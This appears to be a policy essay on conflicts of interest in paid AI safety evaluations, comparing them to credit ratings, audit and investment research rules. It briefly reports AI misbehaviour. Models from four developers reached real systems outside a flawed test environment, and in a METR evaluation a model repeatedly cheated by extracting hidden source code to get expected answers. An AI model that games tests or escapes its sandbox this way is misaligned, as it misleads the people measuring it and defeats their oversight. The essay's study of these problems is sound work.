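A developer can also shop with a single test by running it several times and publishing the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the expected best score of N trials:

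μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between trials. The formula overstates the effect when N is small. For three trials it gives a gain of about 1.48σ, while the true figure for normally distributed scores is about 0.85σ. Even the smaller gain is enough to make a mediocre model look good if the test is noisy.

Economists developed the theory of shopping to explain credit ratings. The company or bank that sells a bond, called the issuer, usually pays the agency that rates the bond. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives,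 while others trust whatever rating they see. The agency's reputation suffers if a bond with a high rating defaults.

In this model, two agencies often serve the market worse than one, because the issuer gets two chances at a good rating and can choose to publish only the good one. Investors could in principle learn more from two ratings if they saw both. This matters for IVOs because their supporters expect competition to make private verifiers better. As evidence, Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2009), who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor to Moody's and S&P.

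The model also predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more when issuers bring repeat business or large deals, and when more investors are trusting. For the first prediction, Bolton and colleagues cite He, Qian and Strahan (2009), who found that agencies rated structured products (securities built from many loans, such as mortgages) more favourably when the issuer was large.

Ratings inflation and ratings shopping need different remedies. Bolton and colleagues modeled a plan to make issuers pay before they see the rating. In the model, agencies stop inflating ratings to win the fee, but issuers can still hide ratings they don't like. To prevent that, agencies would have to disclose every rating an issuer requested. Bolton and colleagues also describe Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), who assumed that agencies always report honestly and found that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity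 to shop.

AI evaluation is noisy, but a developer can't shop among evaluators as easily as a bond issuer can shop among rating agencies. Few evaluators are qualified, and giving an unreleased model to three of them is slow and risky. A developer can more easily seek a favorable result within one evaluation, by choosing the model version, the risks to test and the results to cite.

Bond ratings also have a common scale. If S&P rates a bond and Moody's doesn't, investors can at least wonder why, and in Bolton and colleagues' model they do learn something from an issuer's refusal to buy a rating. But AI evaluators test different things by different methods. If a system card contains no outside test for deception, the developer may have hidden a bad result or never commissioned the test.

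Rating agencies also differ from AI evaluators in that they can form some view of a company from its public accounts, without special access. Making developers pay in advance would be a weaker remedy in AI than in Bolton and colleagues' model, because a developer who dislikes a report can still refuse the evaluator access next time.

### Evidence that the payer matters

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays for ratings comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched. A general improvement in the economy, for example, would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it couldn't explain a change in the difference between them.

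When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that had lower credit quality or probably earned S&P higher fees, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

Jiang and colleagues' summary of their study (2011) gives an average increase of about 20% of a rating category for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase reduced the extra interest that issuers paid by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Who paid for the rating therefore seems to have had a modest effect.

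Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and reaches a more favourable conclusion, arguing that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better private information. Agencies that charged issuers came to predict defaults more accurately and promptly than those that charged investors. When they were more optimistic about a company, its later profits also tended to be higher.

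The strongest case for close ties between evaluators and developers is that an evaluator that works with a developer may learn things a more distant one can't. Better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict was greatest, though riskier companies may also have had more private information to share. The two studies could both be right if ratings became better informed on average but too generous for some clients.

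S&P's earlier ratings may also have been biased, even though investors paid for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which the paying investor's financial position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. If S&P's paying investors preferred cautious ratings, some of the 1974 increase may have corrected an earlier downward bias.

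A contract to evaluate a frontier model matters more to the evaluator than a typical bond rating did to a rating agency. Moody's and S&P rated bonds for many companies in the 1970s, so few of those companies could threaten an agency's survival. The market for mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis is a closer match for AI. Bolton and colleagues cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission finding that 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of subprime mortgage securities. They also cite Griffin and Tang (2009), who found that agencies often adjusted their own models' output for structured products before settling on a rating, and tended to adjust it upwards.

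### How much does reputation help?

An evaluator has little to sell if nobody believes its reports, so it has a reason to be honest even when a client would prefer otherwise. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, tested whether this incentive outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. An agency that protects its clients should be slow to downgrade them, so bond prices should fall before the downgrade. Using about 2,000 rating changes, they examined how far bond prices had anticipated the downgrades. They found that conflicts of interest had no important influence on rating changes, and that concern for reputation seemed to explain the agencies' behaviour better.

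Covitz and Harrison published this three years before many structured products with the highest rating, AAA, began to collapse. Their finding concerned ordinary bonds, so the collapse doesn't refute it, but it suggests that reputation protects readers less well when products are new and complex, a few clients provide most of the business, and profits are high. Bolton and colleagues note that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In their model, agencies inflate ratings most in a boom, when they are least likely to get caught. The AI industry seems worryingly similar in all these respects.

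An evaluator's mistake also harms its reputation only if someone discovers it. When a highly rated bond defaults, everyone can see it. If an evaluator understates the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, the error may never be discovered, because even a dangerous model may not cause a disaster. The chance of exposure probably varies a lot between findings. Once a model is public, anyone can try to break its safeguards, so an evaluator that exaggerated their strength risks being found out. Errors in a review of internal documents are harder to find, because outsiders can't easily repeat the review.

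In other cases, an evaluator criticised a developer and kept working with it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the danger of AI automating research and development. In the original version of its review, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic still gave METR internal data for the study it published that November. In the inequality, p_u was evidently well above zero for METR. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and dropping it would have embarrassed Anthropic. A small, little-known firm may not get the same treatment.

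### Has anyone measured this bias in AI?

No published study appears to have measured how much payment or access biases AI safety evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on when, why and how evaluators can be swayed, and suggests building on studies of auditors and professional judgment. So the argument that AI evaluators are biased rests on theory and evidence from other industries.

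Simulations add only a little evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates "evaluator capture", in which an evaluator that depends on developers' revenue becomes a less useful source of information. In runs that used language models, one simulated developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average, while average safety across developers fell only slightly. The results did not fit one of the paper's hypotheses about which developers would benefit, and they can't show how real evaluators behave.

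The study by Jiang and colleagues would be hard to repeat in AI, because two evaluators rarely run the same test on the same model, and nothing equivalent to a bond default shows which one was right. An experiment might work better. Researchers could give several evaluators the same model, randomly choose which ones the developer pays, and compare their reports. Economists ran a similar experiment in Gujarat, where they changed how auditors of polluting factories were paid and assigned. The researchers could also plant a known flaw in the model and check whether each report identified it. They would need a developer willing to let every evaluator publish its findings.

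## What changes when evaluation is bundled with other services or bought through an intermediary?

An evaluator that tests a developer's model may also sell that developer monitoring, software or advice. When these services are bundled, meaning sold together and often at one price, an unwelcome finding can cost the evaluator much more income than the next evaluation would bring. In other cases, the buyer deals only with an intermediary, a firm or fund that chooses or pays the evaluator or resells its work. The buyer may then not learn who did the testing or what they earned.

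### Evaluating your own product

In a hypothetical contract, a developer pays a firm $1 million a year, $800,000 for monitoring its models and $200,000 for evaluating their safety. During the evaluation, the firm finds that its monitoring misses most of the behaviour it is meant to catch. If the firm reports this, the developer may well cancel the monitoring, so the firm would be risking $800,000 a year, four times its evaluation fee. A firm that sold only the evaluation would have no monitoring income to lose.

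The ratio could be much worse when measured in profit. If the monitoring is mostly software, it might earn a 60% margin, while an evaluation that takes weeks of skilled labour might earn 10%. The firm would then be risking $480,000 in monitoring profit to stay honest in an evaluation that earns it $20,000.

The bias can also run the other way. Before the developer has bought the monitoring, the firm gains by finding problems that its product would fix. To judge which way the report may be biased, readers therefore need to know what the firm has already sold and what it still hopes to sell.

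If the contract lists only "$1 million for safety services", nobody outside can work out the ratio. The developer could reward a lenient evaluation by overpaying for next year's monitoring, even though the evaluation fee is fixed. To prevent this, a promise like OpenAI's that payment never depends on results would have to cover every payment to the firm. The firm could also offer the evaluation almost free to win the monitoring contract, which would make it hard for organisations that only evaluate to compete.

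Separate contracts don't remove the conflict of interest. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools could affect its evaluation of Anthropic even if the two are billed separately.

### Goodfire's several roles

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, sells Ember, a software platform for working out what happens inside a model. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presents Ember as a way to shape a model's behaviour and improve its performance as well as to understand it. At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. thezvi welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four.

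There is nothing wrong with Goodfire doing contract work, but OpenAI announced this work alongside three other assessments under the heading of independent assessment, so a hurried reader might treat Goodfire's findings as an outside check on OpenAI. The findings will also be demonstrations of Goodfire's product. Catching a serious fault in a training run would be excellent advertising for the platform. Goodfire would have little reason to publicise a fault the platform missed, and it may be among the few organisations able to notice the miss.

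OpenAI may also have wanted to buy Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

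The reported price was more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in its previous funding round, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The two companies did not reach a deal. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays The Information's reporting, Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run.

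That refusal is some evidence against the suspicion that Goodfire will flatter OpenAI in the hope of being bought. But OpenAI could make another offer, and the gap between the two valuations, at least $3.75 billion, is far larger than any plausible assessment fee. The reported reason for refusing also gives Goodfire a motive to please OpenAI, since a company that plans to sell to several developers will want to keep one of the largest as a customer.

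Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake would not bar the assessment. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It probably has very little, since IT之家 reports that it invested $1 million, or 2% of the $50 million round. A reader told only that "Anthropic has invested in Goodfire" would probably worry too much about the investment and wouldn't know to worry about the acquisition talks.

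### When a developer owns the testing tool

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses red-team AI products. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work, and to add reports to help customers meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

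A bank that buys agents on Frontier can therefore get the agents, the safety tests and the records of those tests from OpenAI. The tests may be very good, and building them in will probably lead more customers to run them. But they are still first-party tests, and if the bank passes the results to its insurer, the insurer should know that.

Promptfoo's software also works with models from OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and Google, according to Sacra, which publishes profiles of private companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that more than 125,000 developers used the software at the time of the purchase. Some of them presumably use this OpenAI-owned tool to decide whether a competitor's model is safe enough to buy.

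OpenAI could in theory tilt Promptfoo's tests towards its own models, but this would be easy to catch because Promptfoo remains open source. Anyone can read the code, and Anthropic or Google could complain about an unfair test. Sacra also reports that the core evaluation software runs on the user's own computer without sending prompts elsewhere, so OpenAI doesn't automatically learn how rival models perform. Outsiders have less protection against neglect. If OpenAI's engineers spend their time on tests for OpenAI's agents, the tests for other models may slowly go out of date.

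### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can hack and then recommends safeguards. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the company has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms. Sharing an evaluator can expose several developers to the same error. In 2026, an error in Irregular's test environment let models from four developers reach real systems outside the test.

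The companies gave slightly different accounts of who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. That wording seems to leave some of the responsibility with Anthropic. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The Indian Express that the models had made the problem worse by acting unexpectedly.

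Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Anthropic found the problem first, while analysing its own data, and told Irregular. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and mentioned related incidents at other developers. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties had been notified, but didn't say by whom.

The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta later that week. When Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson said the company could not "go into further details". Google confirmed on 18 September that its model was also involved. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four cases were the same issue and that it had told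 the relevant developers in late July.

If that is right, Irregular knew about Google's case for about six weeks after Martin asked. An evaluator with four clients usually owes each of them confidentiality, so Irregular may have had to let Google decide when to speak. But the public still had a misleading picture. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would mean something different from one badly configured test environment, and readers in August couldn't tell how much the test environment explained.

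The response also left Irregular examining its own mistake. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for its account of what had happened to the affected site. Irregular was preparing a white paper, which OpenAI planned to join, on how to run such tests safely. Irregular probably knows more than most about what went wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue working with it. But an outside investigator would have had less reason to go easy on Irregular and would not have risked losing developer clients.

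Sharing an evaluator has advantages. Irregular could warn OpenAI and Meta about a problem that Anthropic had spotted, and an evaluator with several clients depends less on each of them. But if Irregular tested four models for hacking, a single mistake could affect all four results. Someone who reads in each model's system card that an outside firm tested it may think that four different firms did the testing.

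### Paying through an intermediary

Irregular's clients at least knew whom they had hired, but a business customer that buys through an intermediary may not know who did the evaluation. Suppose a hospital pays a compliance platform $100,000 for an evaluation of an AI product. The platform keeps $30,000 if it hires an evaluator that charges $70,000 for four weeks of testing, and $70,000 if it hires one that charges $30,000 for one week. Either way, the hospital pays the same price and receives a report with the platform's logo on it.

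Suppose instead that the platform earns a 20% referral fee from whichever evaluator gets the work. It would earn $14,000 for recommending the expensive evaluator and $6,000 for the cheaper one, so its incentive is reversed. That could push the hospital towards more testing than it needs. Telling the hospital that the platform "may receive compensation" is therefore not very useful, because the hospital needs to know how that compensation is calculated.

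An intermediary can also become the client that the evaluator is afraid of losing. If a platform sends an evaluator 50 jobs a year at $30,000 each, all for different customers, the evaluator gets $1.5 million from the platform. A platform whose customers want quick passes may stop using an evaluator that fails too many of them. Each customer accounts for only 2% of that income, so an evaluator that checked its dependence customer by customer would miss its dependence on the platform.

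Subcontracting creates a milder version of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has enough expertise. This is sensible, since one evaluation may require experts in virology, hacking and model training. But if the report names only the lead auditor, readers can't check the subcontractors for conflicts of interest, such as a virologist who works for the developer's biggest investor.

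An intermediary can also reduce conflicts of interest if it answers to someone other than the developer and prevents the developer from choosing the evaluator. The hospital has a problem because of how the platform earns its money and because the hospital can't see how it does so.

### Enron and auditors' other work

Financial regulators have dealt with bundling for decades. Their most famous case involved Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, and its client Enron, an energy company. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so its external auditors were partly relying on their own firm's work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting to large accounting errors, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

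Enron paid its auditor about 1.1 times as much for other services as for the audit, far below the ratio of four in the invented AI contract. Enron published these figures in 2001, months before it collapsed, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had begun requiring companies to do so. The disclosure doesn't seem to have alarmed many investors.

Capping the share of revenue an auditor can get from one client would not have helped either, because Enron's $52 million was roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. The money mattered far more to the partners in Houston who ran the account. Similarly, an AI developer's fees could be a small share of a large consulting firm's revenue but matter far more to the small specialist unit that does the evaluations.

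Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bans a company's auditor from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal auditing, management functions, investment banking and legal services. Most of the bans follow from the idea that auditors shouldn't check their own work, act as the client's managers or argue the client's case. Auditors can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

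The SEC then revised its disclosure rules. US public companies now report what they paid their auditor in each of the last two years under four headings: audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. In 2014 the EU went further and generally capped an auditor's fees for permitted non-audit services to a major client at 70% of its average audit fee from that client. The equivalent figure in the invented AI contract would be 400%.

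The evidence that fees for other services made audits worse is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used newly published fee figures for about 3,000 companies. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat earnings forecasts, and had larger unexplained accounting adjustments. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating reported profits.

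Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) then showed, in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, that these results depended on how researchers measured the adjustments. After allowing for the companies' financial performance, they found no systematic evidence that auditors had given in to clients. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied the warning that a client may not survive another year, which auditors control more directly. They found no significant link between fees for other services and whether auditors gave troubled companies that warning.

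*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined each type of service separately. Companies that bought information systems or internal auditing from their auditor, two of the services Congress banned, were no more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Companies that bought more tax services were less likely to have to, perhaps because the tax work taught auditors something useful. There was some sign of more corrections among companies that bought unspecified other services.

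These studies can't settle whether extra services corrupt audits, because companies choose which services to buy. A company in trouble may hire more consultants, and its accounts may be worse for reasons unrelated to its auditor's motives. But the studies make it hard to claim that every extra service corrupts an audit. The kind of service may matter more than the total spent, and a single combined price would hide which kinds were bought.

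Frankel and colleagues could study the question because companies had to publish their auditors' fees. Nobody could run the same study on AI evaluators today, because the equivalent fee data isn't public.

### MiFID II and the price of research

European investment research had a problem closer to the hospital's. Fund managers traditionally paid a broker one commission for both trading and research. The commission came out of the fund, so the manager, like the compliance platform, was an intermediary spending someone else's money. Investors paid for research without seeing its price, and the manager had a reason to choose a broker for its research even if another would trade more cheaply.

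The EU law MiFID II, which took effect in January 2018, made brokers price research separately from trading. Fund managers then had to pay for research with their own money or through a special account with a budget and a charge that their clients could see. Many chose to use their own money and bought less research. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2019 that research budgets had fallen by about 20 to 30%.

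The supply of research fell, but its quality seems to have improved. *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that fewer analysts covered European companies after the change, mainly because large companies that had many analysts lost some of them. The remaining forecasts were more accurate, partly because weaker analysts dropped out. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope, Huang and Moldovan, 2020) also found fewer analysts and better research, and some evidence that shares became harder to trade.

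Politicians worried that small companies were losing coverage, although Guo and Mota's results suggest that large ones lost more. In 2021 the EU let managers pay jointly for trading and research on companies worth less than €1 billion. In 2024 it agreed to extend this to companies of any size, subject to conditions such as telling clients which payment method the manager uses. The UK also restored a joint payment option that year.

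Separate prices seem more likely to improve AI evaluation when the buyer is a bank or hospital that will suffer if the model fails than when the buyer is the developer. Fund managers spending their own money wanted accurate forecasts, so they dropped the analysts whose work was poor. A developer that sees a separate price for evaluation may instead drop a strict evaluator.

### The case for bundles

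The best argument for bundling is that few people can do this work. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so a rule against both evaluating and advising a developer could force the best specialists to choose between the two. Many would probably choose advising, which may well pay better, and leave the evaluations to people who know less.

Having one team both evaluate and monitor also means that the developer only has to arrange access once, and that fewer people handle material that would be dangerous to leak. To give an outside team access to unreleased models, the developer has to vet the team's staff, set up secure computers and explain its internal systems.

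Repairs can also be faster when the team that finds a fault helps fix it. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute that publishes its models and training data, describes how Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. A team that only reported the behaviour would have left someone else to find those examples. If a dangerous fault appears during a training run, waiting for a second team to understand it could take weeks.

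Even so, one team can find and repair a fault and another can tell the public it is gone. For example, Goodfire could repair a model and Apollo Research could test whether the repair worked. This requires a second team, but its job is narrower than repeating all of Goodfire's work. A developer might reasonably skip the separate test for a minor bug but insist on it before telling customers that it has fixed a dangerous one.

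It might be better to bundle evaluation with insurance than with monitoring. A firm that evaluated a model and also insured its users would lose money if it passed a dangerous model, so it would have a reason to be strict. This incentive applies only to harms the policy covers, and only up to the policy's limit. If the policy pays out at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $10 billion accident as from a $10 million one, and many AI evaluations are supposed to help prevent accidents of the larger size.

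### What an itemised disclosure would contain

If some bundles are worth keeping, readers need enough detail to tell which ones to distrust. The table applies this to the hypothetical $1 million contract and adds a few more invented figures.

| What to disclose | Example | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Financial relationships, including shareholdings | A rival developer owns 1% of the evaluator | AI: *Frontier AI Auditing* wants mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and AEF-1 covers shareholdings |
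| Fees for each service over two years | $800,000 for monitoring, $200,000 for evaluation | Finance: US rules on auditors' fees |
| The price of the evaluation if bought alone | $350,000 | Finance: adapted from MiFID II |
| Referral fees and markups, and how they are calculated | A reseller keeps 15% | Finance: rules on brokers' and advisers' payments |
| Who did the testing | A subcontractor did 20% of the hours | Finance: US auditors name other firms that did at least 5% of the work |
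| The client's share of income, for the firm and for the unit doing the work | 3% of the firm's revenue, 40% of the unit's | Finance: adapted from limits on dependence on one client |
| Whether the evaluation covers the evaluator's own product | Yes, the monitoring | Finance: adapted from the bans in Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Recent talks about a purchase or investment | Talks ended in August | Adapted from conflict rules on job offers and recent employment |

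*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for standard terms of engagement and cooling-off periods between jobs at developers and auditors, but its general call for disclosure doesn't by itself require a separate figure for each service. The practice of giving separate figures comes from finance. Without them, "the evaluator also provides other services" could describe a $5,000 training course or an $800,000 monitoring contract.

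The stand-alone price of an evaluation helps readers spot a misleading breakdown of a bundle's price. The seller decides how to divide a $1 million bundle, so it could list the evaluation at $500,000 to make the monitoring look less important. If it would have charged $350,000 for the evaluation alone, readers can see that the $500,000 figure is suspect. If the bundle instead lists the evaluation at $200,000, the developer is getting a $150,000 discount on it for also buying the monitoring. An evaluator that has never sold an evaluation separately would have to estimate the stand-alone price, and a lenient auditor might accept almost any estimate.

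Acquisition talks are the hardest thing to disclose publicly. Companies usually keep them secret for good reasons, and a rule that forced Goodfire to reveal an offer could wreck the deal or change the price. A better rule might require the evaluator to tell a third party in confidence and stop work on any public assessment while the talks continue. After the talks end, the evaluator could disclose that they took place but withhold the price.

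Developers will also object that fees are commercially sensitive. In many cases the evaluator could publish the ratios between fees instead of the amounts. Readers don't need to know that the invented contract is worth $1 million if they know that monitoring brings in four times as much as the evaluation meant to check it.

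## What can readers of a published evaluation not see?

An evaluator can publish its fees, or even the ratios between them, only if its contract with the developer allows it. The contract may also restrict what the evaluator can reveal about its methods, its results and the tests it wanted to run but couldn't. Readers of the report seldom see the contract, though in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators that test its models before release.

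### OpenAI's contract terms

In these excerpts, OpenAI calls the evaluator the "Supplier". The clause that keeps the fee confidential also covers all the other terms, including the deadline, OpenAI's rights over the report and the confidentiality clause itself. So if a report mentions no restrictions, readers can't conclude that there were none.

The same clause makes the evaluator's own "Work Product" confidential. Confidentiality agreements usually protect secrets that one side shares with the other, but this one also covers what the evaluator discovers. If a tester finds that an unreleased model will plan a cyberattack when asked in Welsh, that finding is OpenAI's confidential information.

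A separate clause lets the evaluator use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the publication in writing. The approval condition gives OpenAI the most power, because it applies even to a report that contains no confidential information.

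Anything an evaluator produces or discovers by using an unreleased model also counts as confidential until OpenAI releases that model to the public. This is workable for a model about to launch, since the evaluator can publish soon afterwards if OpenAI approves. But if an evaluator found a model so dangerous that OpenAI decided not to release it, the results would stay confidential and the public might never see them.

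Under another, more generous excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret, though the developer may have replaced the model by then. Researchers can also include results from publicly available models in noncommercial publications without OpenAI's approval. But this excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different kind of agreement. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, and readers can't tell which evaluators signed which terms.

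OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are good reasons to read a draft, since evaluators make mistakes and a careless sentence could help someone attack a model. However, the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those reasons. Accuracy can also be a matter of opinion. The engineers who built a model's safeguards may see "the safeguards were easy to bypass" as a factual error. OpenAI later told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, which would be a narrower right than the one in the clause.

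### The FrontierMath case

Secrecy about funding had already caused trouble for Epoch AI and its mathematics test, FrontierMath, which it announced in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support that day in a new version of its paper, but few people noticed until a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it in January 2025.

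Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Epoch AI had told only some of them that an AI company was providing money, and it hadn't named the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

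People who read about o3's score in December therefore didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and had most of the answers. OpenAI may have obtained the score honestly, but readers who knew this might have waited for someone else to run the test before believing the result.

In January 2025 Epoch AI explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors, before they took part, about industry funding and access to their work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. To keep that promise, it must refuse any contract that forbids disclosure, which is easier for an organisation with other sources of income.

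### Three investigations by METR

METR, by contrast, has described confidential terms in its reports. It published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away an expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

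METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. If those scores were private, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing an alarming conclusion drawn from them.

METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also defended the review, saying that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential.

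The footnote is more useful than a bare claim of independence, because readers learn what OpenAI could have done and what METR says happened. But it appears only in a report that OpenAI approved, so if OpenAI had blocked the report, the public would not have seen the footnote either.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages for its November 2026 study of Anthropic's pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes posts in which METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment "more than we consider ideal".

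The full report estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. In public, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that much of the speedup came from using AI to improve AI. The cause matters because a speedup from AI's own help could lead to further speedups, while one from a single batch of better data would not. NDTV reports that METR's team had some disagreements, although the group believed that the rate of improvement had doubled. Without the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the doubts were justified.

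Anthropic redacted the details out of concern that they were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish said such a speedup would worsen the risks that worried METR, and that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The safety argument is plausible, since a rival would like to know which methods had worked. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which reason applied to which passage. METR released the study on 5 November, and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. An investor would want to know what caused the speedup and whether competitors could copy it.

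There is no evidence that the share offering influenced the redactions. McCandlish said that Anthropic and METR had begun the process earlier in the year, and METR was still able to publish its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. To reassure readers, a second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

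A lack of time limited METR's unpaid investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days.

The three investigators had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Because the investigators disclosed these limits, readers can discount the findings accordingly. Someone who heard only that outside experts had investigated the incident would probably assume the investigation was much more thorough.

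### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that allow much longer investigations. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

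The four agreements differ a lot, as the terms described by the assessors and quoted by thezvi make clear.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits that affect readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, with six people for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo needs further support before it publishes what employees say |
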